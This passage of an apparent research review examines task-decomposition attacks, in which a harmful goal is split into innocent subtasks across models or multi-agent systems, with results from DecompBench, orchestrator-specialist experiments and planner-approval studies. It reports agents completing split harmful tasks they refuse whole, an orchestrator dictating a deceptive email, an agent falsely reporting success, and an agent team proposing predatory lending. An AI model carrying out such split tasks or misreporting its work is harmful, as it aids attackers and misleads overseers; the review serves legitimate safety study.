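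The theorem also limits how far the deployed risk can be from the reference risk in either direction, and a larger model narrows that range. If the reference risk is 0.3, a small model with a limit of 0.5 could have a deployed risk anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and a larger model with a limit of 0.16 could have one from 0.14 to 0.46. Moving from the small model to the large one could therefore raise the risk from 0.1 to 0.4 or lower it from 0.7 to 0.2. If the training data contain nothing from which the composer could build a forbidden result, T is zero, and the theorem keeps a better model's risk closer to zero. Liao and colleagues call the result conditional and say that risk need not rise with scale, so any claim that larger models are more dangerous has to rest on their experiments.

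Another limitation is that their definition of risk can count harm to which the model contributed nothing. A composer that already knew how to cause the harm could ignore the replies, and D and T would still both be high. Glukhov and colleagues avoid this by subtracting what the attacker knew at the start. The theorem also assumes that excess loss doesn't rise as models grow. This is reasonable for models trained only to predict text, but developers train deployed models to refuse some requests, which deliberately moves their answers away from the text they learned from.

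### Dividing the goal and joining the parts

All of these arguments start with a harmful goal that someone has already split into innocent parts, so they can't show how many real goals split that way. Spera examined 900 records of ordinary tasks involving several software tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results together. This suggests that such joint dependencies are common in everyday work. But these tasks were harmless, and a harmful task can have joint dependencies and still include a part that reveals its purpose.

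Glukhov and colleagues describe failures that show some goals are hard to split. In one case, the question was about a single fact, and the attacking model's "subquestion" just repeated it. They think this question has no good decomposition, since there is nothing to reason from. Another question was about the output of a computer program. The attacking model asked about individual variables without including the program, and the other model replied that it couldn't see any code. A subquestion that leaves out the context may look harmless, but it can also be impossible to answer. Liao and colleagues had no usage records to estimate how common such attacks are.

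The difficulty of joining the parts varies just as much. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information is the easy part of making biological weapons, and that the materials and laboratory work stop people. Combining answers does not supply either. With software, joining the parts may take no effort. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that when a model's outputs go to a tool instead of a person, the tool can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden action. An orchestrator that divides a task normally also arranges for the results to fit together, as in the board example, where nobody has to assemble anything after the last agent finishes.

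## Experiments in which the user splits the task

A proof that harmless steps can add up to harm does not establish how often real models will carry out those steps. To measure this, researchers act as the user, give a model the same harmful task whole and in pieces, and compare the rates of refusal and harmful completion.

### One model that refuses and one that complies

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines how a user can split a harmful task between two models. At the time, the most capable models refused most harmful requests. Models that anyone could download refused fewer, but often lacked the skill to carry them out. Many harmful tasks have a hard part that is innocent and an easy part that is harmful, so a user can give the hard part to the capable model and the easy part to the weak one without having to bypass the capable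 model's safeguards. The experiments test a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI Snake Oil* that a model can't judge misuse without the context.

In their formal model, the user has a set of models and a test r, where r(o) = 1 if the output o is the harmful result the user wants and 0 otherwise. On each turn, the user looks at everything the models have produced so far, picks a model and a prompt, and receives an output. The user wins if one of the outputs has r(o) = 1 within N turns, and loses otherwise. The user also has to be limited in some way, because someone who could already write the harmful output would gain nothing from using a model.

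For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100 programming problems with three security flaws each, which made 300 tasks. A task counted as done if the program worked and contained the flaw. The capable model, one of three sizes of Claude 3, wrote an ordinary program, and a weak model from the Llama 2 or Mistral family added the flaw.

The pair might do better merely because the task was split, regardless of which models did the parts. To check this, the researchers had one model do all the parts as a control, and also gave that model the whole task in a single request.

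| Model | Whole task, alone | Split task, alone | Split task, with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | – |

The control is most informative for Llama 2 70B. This model refused 46% of tasks when given them whole and only 3% when it did both parts itself, but its success rate barely changed. It evidently lacked a good program to start from, because it succeeded 43% of the time when Opus supplied one. Opus refused every request that mentioned a flaw.

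That 43% is also the most striking result among the fifteen pairings the researchers tried. Thirteen pairings did better than either model alone, and the median gain over the better model was 8 percentage points. The method requires a weak model that complies, and pairings with Llama 2 13B gained little because it refused more than 80% of the time regardless of its partner.

GPT-4 judged the code. Jones and colleagues had 12,000 outputs, too many for paid experts to check, and they admit that some of the research team struggled to check the programs without a model's help. GPT-4's errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but they could explain some of the gains of a few percentage points. A parallel test with image generators, which involved explicit images of adults, avoided this problem because the researchers labeled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing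 how each was made. Together, the two generators succeeded on 14% to 54% of prompts, depending on the type of scene, while neither exceeded 12% alone.

In an automated variant, a model split the tasks instead of the user. Mixtral alone succeeded on 10.8% of 130 hacking tasks. It succeeded on 8.5% when it did every part of the split tasks, and on 21.5% when it shared them with Opus, which never exceeded 1.5% by itself. The gain from 14 tasks to 28 is real but far smaller than the main result for code.

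Jones and colleagues expected such misuse to grow as models improved, but their results give only weak evidence that improvements in the capable model contribute to this. Replacing the smallest Claude 3 model with the largest changed the five weak models' success rates by between −1 and +8 percentage points, and each change was less than twice its standard error.

Liao and colleagues studied the question again in 2026, using 600 harmful goals. They had one model write five questions for each goal and combine the answers, and varied only the model that answered the questions. Four other models compared the results in pairs and chose the one that would help more with the goal. Larger models won more often within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Across families, both size and refusals mattered. DeepSeek's chat model declined 11% of the questions outright, and its results were comparatively harmless.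 GPT-5.2 declined under 2% outright and 19% partially, but its results were still competitive, so a partial refusal can still contain a lot of useful information. Comparing results in pairs ranks the models but can't show whether any of the results would have worked.

### Building tasks that come apart

In every pairing that Jones and colleagues tested, one model was given the harmful purpose and complied. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a stricter test designed so that the same safety-trained agent receives every part of a task and no part reveals the harmful purpose. The first version, released in June 2026, had 250 tasks and results for three agents. A later revision has 253 tasks and results for seven agents.

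The agents work in a test environment that runs real software, including a code-hosting service, a database, a file store and a chat service. Some tasks include simulated colleagues who answer messages. The harms fall into eight categories. Financial crime and tampering with audit records together made up nearly half the tasks in the first release.

A valid task has to meet four criteria:

- The whole task is harmful in itself.
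- It takes a sequence of steps that depend on each other, so no single action completes it.
- No subtask is a harmful instruction when read alone, but finishing all of them finishes the task.
- The whole task is too hard for a weak model without safety training. Otherwise a user would have no reason to split it.

Kothamasu and colleagues built the second criterion into the structure of the tasks. They wrote 101 outlines by hand, each a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show which steps need another's output. A program filled in the steps from a catalog of 335 actions that the software allows, a model discarded implausible combinations, and GPT-4o turned each remaining graph into a written request. The researchers then checked the tasks. GPT-4o divided the requests into 1,522 subtasks, usually about six per request.

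For the third criterion, they gave every subtask to three safety classifiers, known as guard models. The guards passed 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the subtasks. On a random sample of 150, each guard agreed with a human annotator about 95% to 99% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because if nearly all the subtasks are innocent, a guard that passed everything would agree with the annotator almost as often. Each guard also flagged about 40 to 50 subtasks. If these were spread over different tasks, up to a fifth of the tasks would have a part that looks suspicious on its own. The third criterion therefore holds for most of the benchmark, but probably not all.

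### Refused whole, accepted in pieces

Each agent received every task in both forms. In the split form, the researchers cleared the agent's history before each subtask, so the agent could learn about earlier subtasks only from what remained in the environment, such as a saved file. They reset the environment before each new task.

The researchers inspected the environment afterwards to decide whether an agent had done the harm, instead of relying on the agent's report. Each task has a list of checkpoints. Most are concrete, such as whether a certain row is in the database, and a model judges the rest, such as whether a forged document is plausible. A task counts as completed only if it passes all its checkpoints. An agent counts as refusing a task if it explicitly declines the whole request or any subtask.

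| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

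Six of the seven agents refused roughly nine in ten whole tasks, but each of them refused at most one in six split tasks. This drop is more striking because a split task gave an agent about six chances to refuse, and a single refusal counted as refusing the task. Their harmful completion rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%.

Qwen3-Coder is the exception. It refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks and completed some of them, so splitting could prevent fewer refusals. It still had the lowest completion rate on split tasks, because it is the least capable of the seven models at this kind of work.

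The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused more split tasks and completed fewer than those companies' older models. This goes against the expectation that better models make split tasks more dangerous. The two new models were each run only once, but with 253 tasks, chance would change their rates by about 3 percentage points, and Opus 5's completion rate is 25 points below Haiku 4.5's.

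Additional refusals account for only 8 of those 25 points. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the other 17 to lapses of skill, which would be surprising in the stronger model. This may be a result of their rule, which counts any unfinished task without an explicit refusal as a lapse of skill. An agent that quietly leaves out a dubious step therefore gets the same label as one that mistypes a command.

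By this rule, lapses of skill made up 68% to 97% of the failures on split tasks, depending on the agent. Misuse of a service's commands was the most common cause of these failures for four of the seven agents, and no cause accounted for more than 30% of any agent's failures of this kind. GPT-5 mini tended to fail late, with 57% of its first errors in the final third of the sequence.

Splitting a task can itself cause failures. In one run, an agent misread a simulated colleague's reply and passed on the wrong value. Each later subtask used that value, while the agent kept reporting success. Other runs failed only on quality. In one, an agent inserted false records but copied identification numbers from existing rows, which made the forgery easy to spot. The completion rate does not count such quality failures.

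The full completion rate is more reliable than partial scores. Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4% of the whole tasks but still passed 13.7% of all their checkpoints, far more than the few tasks it attempted could normally account for. It may have carried out some steps before refusing, or some checkpoints may not require a harmful act.

### A hidden purpose and a ready-made plan

Splitting a task hides its purpose, which gives the agent less reason to refuse. It also gives the agent a plan, because the user has already worked out which steps the task needs and in what order. A plan might help any agent complete more work, harmful or not.

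Let R be the refusal rate and s the share of tasks that an agent completes among those it doesn't refuse. The published figures imply that no agent completed a task after refusing it, so

harmful completion rate = (1 − R) × s

Splitting a task should lower R by hiding the purpose and raise s by supplying a plan. Qwen3-Coder attempted enough whole tasks to allow an estimate of both effects. With splitting, its R fell from 23.9% to 1.8% and its s rose from about 21% to 33%. If only R had changed, it would have completed about 20% of the split tasks. Fewer refusals therefore explain 4 to 5 percentage points of the 16-point rise in the share of tasks it completed, and the higher s explains the rest. The estimate assumes that the whole tasks it refused were about as hard as the ones it attempted.

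The other five agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, refused too many whole tasks for the same calculation. Across all their runs, they completed none of the roughly 205 whole tasks they didn't refuse, but between 50% and 73% of the split tasks they didn't refuse. If refusals were the only obstacle, they should have completed some of the 205. The plan probably made much of the difference, though the agents may also have dropped the harmful steps without saying so, and the tasks they didn't refuse may have been unusual.

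Kothamasu and colleagues also tested a small Llama 3.1 model that had been altered to remove its refusals. It refused none of the whole tasks, but it completed none and passed about 6% of the checkpoints. Removing refusals is clearly not enough for a model to complete these tasks. But a weak model's results don't show how a strong model without refusals would perform. The researchers also ran this model only on whole tasks. Running it on the split tasks would have isolated the effect of the plan, because splitting could not have reduced its refusals. Running a capable model without refusals on the whole tasks would have shown how much of the low completion rate is due to refusals.

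Experiments with harmless work suggest that a plan can help substantially. In *PSE*, Cao and Liu (2026) gave agents 600 simulated business tasks in areas such as sales and finance. When the agents also received a description of the usual workflows and the relevant tools, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 55% of the tasks instead of about 30%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 38% instead of at most 14%. (The paper's text and table disagree on the starting rates.) The help combined instructions with tools, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planning. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tested a system that divides phone tasks among several agents. Removing the division lowered the system's success rate by 26 percentage points on one set of tasks, but the division brought no significant gain on short tasks that used a single screen.

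A plan doesn't seem to make agents less likely to refuse, however. For *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote 375 harmful tasks that varied separately in length and in how well they concealed their purpose. Refusals fell as concealment increased, for nearly every model at every length, while greater length had no consistent effect. All eight models refused more often when the researchers told them which tool to use at each step than when they had to choose, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rising from 39% to 78%. These agents saw the whole task, unlike an agent given a single fragment. But the result suggests that agents refuse less on DecompBench because they can't see the task's purpose, and that the plan mainly helps them complete it.

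In the same experiments, about three quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started work, presumably because the task's purpose became clearer as it worked. Most of the other models almost never stopped midway. An agent that starts each subtask with an empty history can't accumulate evidence of that purpose from one subtask to the next, so clearing the history removes a safeguard that GPT-5 otherwise has.

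A control with harmless tasks would separate the two effects better. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, pairs every harmful task with a harmless twin that has the same workflow but one changed fact that makes the action safe. An agent that fails on both twins lacks the skill, and one that refuses both is merely cautious. DecompBench has no such twins. If it did, the rise in completion on the harmless ones would directly estimate how much the plan helps.

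### One model in place of many

DecompBench gives all the subtasks to one model and starts it afresh each time. This is a fair substitute for several separate accounts, or for a group of isolated agents, because a model with no history can't know that it did the earlier parts. The runs share an environment, so a file from one subtask may hint at the purpose of the next. But the runs don't exchange messages, so the experiment can't detect a domino effect in the strict sense.

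Using one model may also understate what a determined user could achieve, since such a user could send each subtask to the model most likely to do it well without objecting, as Jones and colleagues did with two models. On the other hand, the experiment had no stateful monitoring, which is tested in benchmarks such as the one by Pramod and colleagues. The researchers also had the tasks split before the test began, so no orchestrator could refuse.

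The size of the effect also depends on the choice of tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues chose tasks that divide cleanly and did not examine how many harmful goals do. They also ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier set of 365 harmful tasks, most of which were not designed to be split. Splitting raised harmful completion from 32.6% to 48.5% for GPT-5 mini and from 31.8% to 44.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, gains of 16 and 13 points, compared with 68 on DecompBench. The agents had refused only about half of the MT-AgentRisk tasks when they saw them whole, so splitting had less room to raise completion. They still refused about a fifth to a quarter of the tasks after the split, which suggests that the pieces revealed more of the harmful goal than those in DecompBench did.

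## Experiments in which the system splits the task

The orchestrator of a multi-agent system reads the whole request and can refuse it, unlike the agents that received ready-made subtasks on DecompBench. Putting a model into such a system could make it safer, because the added agents might object, or less safe, because most of them would have too little information to do so. In experiments presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Hagag and colleagues found both effects, depending on the model, the type of task and how the agents were connected.

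### One model in thirteen arrangements

Hagag and colleagues adapted three existing collections of harmful tasks, all written for single agents. BrowserART has 100 tasks on imitation websites, OS-Harm has 44 usable tasks on a desktop computer, and RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious programs. They gave each task to a single agent and then to systems of up to five agents. Each comparison used the same model in every role and kept the task wording, environment and scoring the same.

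The 13 arrangements vary the agents' roles, topology and memory. In the simplest systems, an orchestrator directs one executor that has all the tools. In others, it directs two, three or four specialists that each have only some of the tools. When four specialists use a browser, one clicks, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one opens pages. When four work on code, one designs the program, one writes it, one reviews it and one tests it. The agents are connected in a star, a chain or a mesh. An agent's memory contains only its own work, its own work and earlier reasoning, or every agent's actions and reasoning.

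The agents' instructions changed along with the architecture, because an orchestrator needs instructions to delegate. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of how the agents are connected, their tools and their role descriptions.

Each run ended in one of four ways: a refusal at the planning stage, a refusal by an agent that had already received work, some harmful action without completion of the task, or completion of the harmful task. A model sorted the runs into these outcomes. The researchers reviewed the cases that a second automated pass had flagged, then checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with the scoring in 7% of those. They corrected the errors they found, but the unchecked logs may contain errors at a similar rate, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

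### GPT-4o with more and fewer specialists

The researchers ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in all 13 arrangements on all three collections, and four other models on some of them. The table gives GPT-4o's results in the nine arrangements in which the agents had only private memory. Each row omits the runs in which the agents did some harm but didn't finish the task.

| Arrangement | Browser: refused at planning | Browser: refused later | Browser: completed | Code: refused at planning | Code: refused later | Code: completed | Desktop: completed (of 44) |
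|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 1% | 10% | 84.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 2 |
| One executor, rough plan | 94% | 0% | 5% | 53.1% | 11.9% | 14.4% | 1 |
| One executor, detailed plan | 90% | 3% | 5% | 47.5% | 13.8% | 23.1% | 2 |
| One executor, step by step | 82% | 4% | 3% | 37.5% | 16.9% | 25.0% | 1 |
| Star, two specialists | 40% | 2% | 38% | 14.4% | 35.6% | 25.6% | 2 |
| Star, three specialists | 43% | 5% | 27% | 13.8% | 38.8% | 23.8% | 3 |
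| Star, four specialists | 45% | 2% | 31% | 25.6% | 31.9% | 17.5% | 4 |
| Chain, four specialists | 53% | 6% | 16% | 8.1% | 26.2% | 42.5% | 7 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 78% | 4% | 7% | 33.1% | 26.9% | 20.6% | 6 |

In the browser, adding an executor did not raise the harmful completion rate, which was 5% whether the plan was rough or detailed and 10% for the single agent. That difference is only five tasks and could be due to chance. Dividing the tools among two specialists raised the rate to 38%, far too large an increase to be due to chance. Having specialists seems to matter more than how many there are. Four specialists completed fewer harmful tasks than two, the opposite of the trend that Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 for larger groups.

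With code, even one executor raised the rate, and the topologies ranked differently than in the browser. In the browser, the star had the highest rate at 31%, followed by the chain at 16% and the mesh at 7%. With code, the chain had the highest rate at 42.5%, followed by the mesh at 20.6% and the star at 17.5%. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a controlled study with synthetic tasks, likewise concludes that topology alone doesn't determine how safe a system is.

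The desktop results are too sparse to rank the arrangements of agents. The single agent's rate of 4.5% is two tasks out of 44, and the 9.1% rate for a star with four specialists is four tasks. Even the chain's result of seven tasks could be due to chance.

A developer who tested only harmless tasks would have had no warning of the increase in harmful completions. GPT-4o completed 39 of 42 harmless browser tasks alone and 40 or 41 with specialists. On code, it completed 58% of harmless tasks alone and between 38% and 48% in a star with specialists. Greater skill therefore can't explain why it completed more of the harmful code tasks. It might explain some of the increase in the browser, where the harmless tasks were too easy to show much improvement.

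### Who could see the goal

Hagag and colleagues attribute the results to what each agent can see. In a star, the isolated specialists see nothing to refuse and the orchestrator concentrates on dividing the work, so no agent judges the whole task. In a chain, a harmful request may look like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the programmer. In a mesh, any agent can recognize the goal and refuse.

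Some of the figures fit this account well. In the browser, specialists in the four-agent star refused only 2 of the 55 tasks that got past the orchestrator, while those in the code star refused about 43%. Splitting a task hides its goal only if the pieces are small enough. A click reveals almost nothing about its purpose, but the agent that writes the code has to produce the complete function, so its instructions usually show what the function is for.

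The account explains the orchestrator's behavior less well. The orchestrator read the same request as the single agent, but its refusals in the browser fell from 75% to 40% when it had two specialists. In one published transcript, GPT-4o refused to send a deceptive email when working alone. As an orchestrator, it had all the information it needed to refuse, but it wrote the email itself and dictated it field by field to specialists, who typed it in and sent it.

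Fewer planning refusals account for half of the 28 additional browser tasks that the system with two specialists completed. The single agent got past planning on 25 tasks and completed 10 of them, or 40%. The system with two specialists got past planning on 60. At the single agent's 40%, it would have completed 24, which is 14 more than the single agent. The other 14 additional completions came from finishing a larger share of the tasks it started. In the code chain, the whole increase came from fewer planning refusals, since the system finished a smaller share of the tasks it started than the single agent did.

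It isn't clear why the orchestrator refused less. Issuing one small instruction at a time could distract it from the overall purpose, but GPT-4o also had to do this in the step-by-step arrangement with one executor, where it refused 82% of the browser tasks at planning. The prompt for a team of specialists may encourage delegation more strongly. With code, the mesh's agents refused only 33% of the tasks at planning, while the single agent refused 84%. A hidden goal doesn't explain this difference, because the mesh's agents could see the goal.

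The memory experiments come closest to directly testing whether specialists comply because they can't see what the others are doing. If they do, showing them everyone's actions and reasoning should make them refuse more. In the browser star, this shared memory left later refusals at 2% and barely changed harmful completion, from 31% to 33%. In the code star, later refusals fell from 32% to 25% and completion rose from 17.5% to 23.8%. Only the code mesh became safer, with completion falling from 20.6% to 15%. The changes for code were about ten tasks out of 160 in either direction, small enough to be chance. On the desktop, shared memory made no difference in the star and added two completed tasks in the mesh.

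These results count against the idea that more context is enough to restore refusals. They don't rule out the visibility account, because a record of clicks and reasoning may still omit the user's original words. Hagag and colleagues present that account as an interpretation and haven't isolated the effect of visibility. The environments differ in their tools, in how evenly those tools are divided among agents, and in how much a single step reveals. To isolate the effect of visibility, researchers would have to show the specialists the original request and change nothing else.

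### Models that held up and models that didn't

The effect in the browser depended heavily on the model. The table gives the harmful completion rate for each of the six models, again with private memory only.

| Model | Single agent | Star, two specialists | Star, four specialists | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
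| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 35% | 26% | 36% |

GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% in any of the 13 arrangements, and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7%. On code, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks under any division of roles, and its worst result was two tasks out of 160 in a chain. The researchers didn't run the other four models on code. They credit better safety training, which is plausible. But a model's refusal rate as a single agent is a poor guide to how often it will refuse when the task is split. Qwen3-VL refused 82% of the browser tasks at the planning stage as a single agent and 23% with two specialists, while GPT-5 mini went from 96% to 86%.

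The completion rate also understates how much splitting the task changed the stronger models' behavior. When GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed plan for one executor, its planning refusals in the browser fell from 93% to 61%. The system completed only 3 tasks, but it took some harmful action in another 25, compared with 3 for the single agent. With GPT-5 mini, the number of tasks with any harmful action rose from 4 to 22. These systems usually stopped or failed before finishing, but a deployed system can't always undo a message it has sent or a file it has deleted.

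On the desktop, GPT-5.4 completed 5 harmful tasks alone and 7 with one executor, and GPT-5 mini completed 2 alone and 7 in a chain. The samples are too small to establish an increase, but these counts are a reason not to assume that the reassuring browser results hold for other kinds of work.

### Other experiments from 2026

The closest thing to an independent check used much smaller systems and no tools. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, wrote 30 harmful scenarios in two versions, one explicit and one reworded to resemble routine office work. They sent each version either straight to an executor or through a planner, which could refuse or write out steps. When they used a planner, they told the executor that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of four executors and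 planned for the other three, while GPT-4o mini planned for Haiku. A model judged whether the executor's reply complied.

| Executor | Explicit, direct | Explicit, through planner | Reworded, direct | Reworded, through planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 1.1% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3% | 31.1% | 64.4% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek chat model | 35.6% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
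| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | 37.8% | 23.3% | 38.9% |

With either wording, the planner lowered compliance for two executors and raised it for the other two, so adding a planner doesn't always make a system less safe. Gemini complied least when it worked alone, but through a planner it complied more often than Haiku and, with explicit requests, more often than GPT-4o mini. This is consistent with the conclusion that how a model behaves alone doesn't predict how it behaves in a system.

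Liu and colleagues usually compare the first column with the last, which combines the effects of the planner and the rewording. GPT-4o mini's compliance is the same in both columns, because rewording raised it by 21 points and the planner's refusals brought it back down. If only the multi-agent system receives reworded requests, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the architecture. Hagag and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every arrangement the same request.

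The planner protected GPT-4o mini mainly by refusing. The executor complied in 6.3% of runs when the planner refused and in 78.6% when the planner produced steps. The 78.6% rate is higher than the 64.4% for reworded requests sent directly to the executor, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a written plan can make a request more dangerous. But the planner probably passed on the milder requests, which the executor might have accepted anyway. A fair comparison would use the executor's compliance rate when it receives those same requests directly.

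Replacing the sentence about approval with an instruction to evaluate the task independently cut GPT-4o mini's compliance from 60% to 13% in a follow-up test. Small differences in role descriptions can evidently have effects as large as those in the browser experiments, where the prompts changed along with the roles.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. With 30 scenarios, none of the separate effects of rewording, planning and approval was significant after correction for the number of tests. The main judge also counted far more replies as compliant than two alternative judges did. On 84 scenarios adapted from other collections, only Gemini still showed a significant increase from the explicit direct request to the reworded request sent through the planner, and that increase was 10 points instead of 30.

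In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a larger and more consistent rise in tests with real desktop software. In their 300 tasks, the user's instruction is innocent and the danger is in the environment, such as a fake login page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks as a single agent and in 92.7% when it operated the screen under a GPT-5 orchestrator. The published category rates imply about 91% with Sonnet in both roles, so using GPT-5 as the orchestrator isn't the main cause of the rise. However, the multi-agent systems had more room to cause harm, because they could take up to 25 screen actions per task, compared with 15 for the single agent. A task counted as harmful if any of three runs caused harm.

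In a follow-up test, Ding and colleagues kept the number of agents the same. They took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused alone but carried out under the orchestrator, and gave them to a single Sonnet agent in two forms. The agent caused harm in 27.9% of the tasks when given the user's original instruction, and in 79.1% when given the orchestrator's subtasks joined into one list. Choosing the tasks with the sharpest contrast exaggerates the size of the effect, but its direction is convincing because only the text of the instruction changed.

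This agent complied even though it received all the subtasks together. It did not receive the user's own statement of the purpose. When the researchers had the model reconstruct that purpose from the list and used the reconstruction as the instruction, harm rose slightly further, to 86.1%. Turning a request into a list of actions can therefore weaken refusals even if one agent reads the whole list, which may be why shared memory had so little effect in the experiments by Hagag and colleagues.

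Ding and colleagues also varied how much the orchestrator delegated at once. The orchestrator refused 5 of 80 tasks when each subtask could last at most two screen actions, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole job at once. Ding and colleagues suggest that writing out the whole job makes the risk easier to notice. The browser results for GPT-4o partly support this, since it refused most often when it planned in advance for one executor.

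Delegating work isn't always harmful in itself. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested a different threat, a forged record planted among a system's files. Delegating to an equally strong agent added almost no errors, while delegating to a weaker one added many.

### Why user-split tasks get through more often

The results for newer models seem to conflict with those on DecompBench. GPT-5 mini, which was tested in both experiments, completed at most 5% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement that Hagag and colleagues tried, but 68% of the DecompBench tasks that were already split when it received them. Two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed between 40% and 50% of these split tasks.

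The most likely explanation is that the orchestrator still reads the full request and usually refuses it. With four specialists in the browser, GPT-5 mini refused 87 of the 100 tasks at the planning stage. On DecompBench, it could not see the full request because the tasks were already split.

The DecompBench figures show that planning refusals alone could produce a gap of this size. GPT-5 mini refused 88.3% of those tasks when it received them whole, and it completed about 72% of the split tasks that it didn't refuse. If it acted as an orchestrator that refused just as often and otherwise wrote equally good subtasks, it would complete about 11.7% × 0.72, or 8%, of the harmful tasks, which is much closer to the 5% in the browser than to 68%.

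Having a model read the whole request is not enough by itself to prevent harm, however. Kothamasu and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 253 whole tasks in DecompBench and told it to split them while keeping the harmful purpose out of each piece. It produced subtasks for all of them. The orchestrator in the browser experiments was told only to give the specialists specific directions. A user who controls the splitting can choose a model and prompt that avoid a refusal, while a user of someone else's system needs its orchestrator to accept the request.

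Several other differences could contribute to the gap:

- Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to divide into innocent parts. Many browser tasks require a harmful piece of writing, such as a defamatory post, which some agent has to compose.
- Their agent did each subtask with its own planning and a full set of tools. A browser specialist often performed a single action, and the orchestrator had to keep the whole job on course.
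- They scored tasks mainly by inspecting the resulting files and databases, while a model judged the browser transcripts.

One experiment could isolate the effect of the orchestrator's refusals. Researchers would run the DecompBench tasks through a star in which GPT-5 mini fills every role, and compare three versions. In the first, the orchestrator receives the whole task and may refuse. In the second, a program replaces the orchestrator and gives the specialists the subtasks that GPT-4o wrote. In the third, the program also shows every specialist the user's original request. The specialists' tools, memory limits and scoring would stay the same, and each harmful task would have a harmless counterpart to measure how well each version works.

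If the orchestrator's refusals during planning are the main protection, harmful completion should be near 8% in the first version and near 68% in the second, while completion of the harmless twins should change much less. If harmful completion fell in the third version, that would mean specialists can also catch the harm once they know the goal. If it stayed near 8% in the second version, the orchestrator's refusals would not explain the difference between the two experiments, which would more likely come from how they equipped their agents.

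## Experiments on discussion between agents

When agents discuss a task, each additional agent could object or could talk the others out of objecting. Such persuasion would be the domino effect in the strict sense. The ablation by Tian and colleagues can't show which happens, because it removed dialogue within the attacking team. Later experiments come closer to showing this, although many change several things at once, such as the number of agents, their roles, their incentives and whether one of them already favors the harmful course.

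### A consultancy and a software team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. In every task, the business goal conflicted with protecting people. Five of the eight authors work at Anthropic, and most of the models tested were Anthropic's Claude models.

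Ten tasks require a consulting proposal, and the researchers modeled each task on a large enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to raise its profit on consumer loans by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities. The team's agents have roles such as research director, cost analyst and web searcher. They email each other, and a communication director writes the final proposal. The single agent receives the list of roles and has to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

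The other two tasks involve programming. One is to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories attract more views. The other is to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge. A project manager divides the work among coders, who must get a colleague's approval for each piece and otherwise have no contact with each other.

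Every result received a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. Seven models from different companies scored the proposals using a rubric from consulting competitions and another adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. To score the software, the researchers ran the finished programs on new data and measured views, misinformation, costs and missed sepsis cases.

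In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Shen and colleagues report that on the loan task, Claude Opus 4.1 working alone scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent called the request predatory lending and proposed programs to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas, keeping them in debt through automatic refinancing offers, and preparing paperwork to satisfy regulators.

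The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, for Opus 4.1 and its successor.

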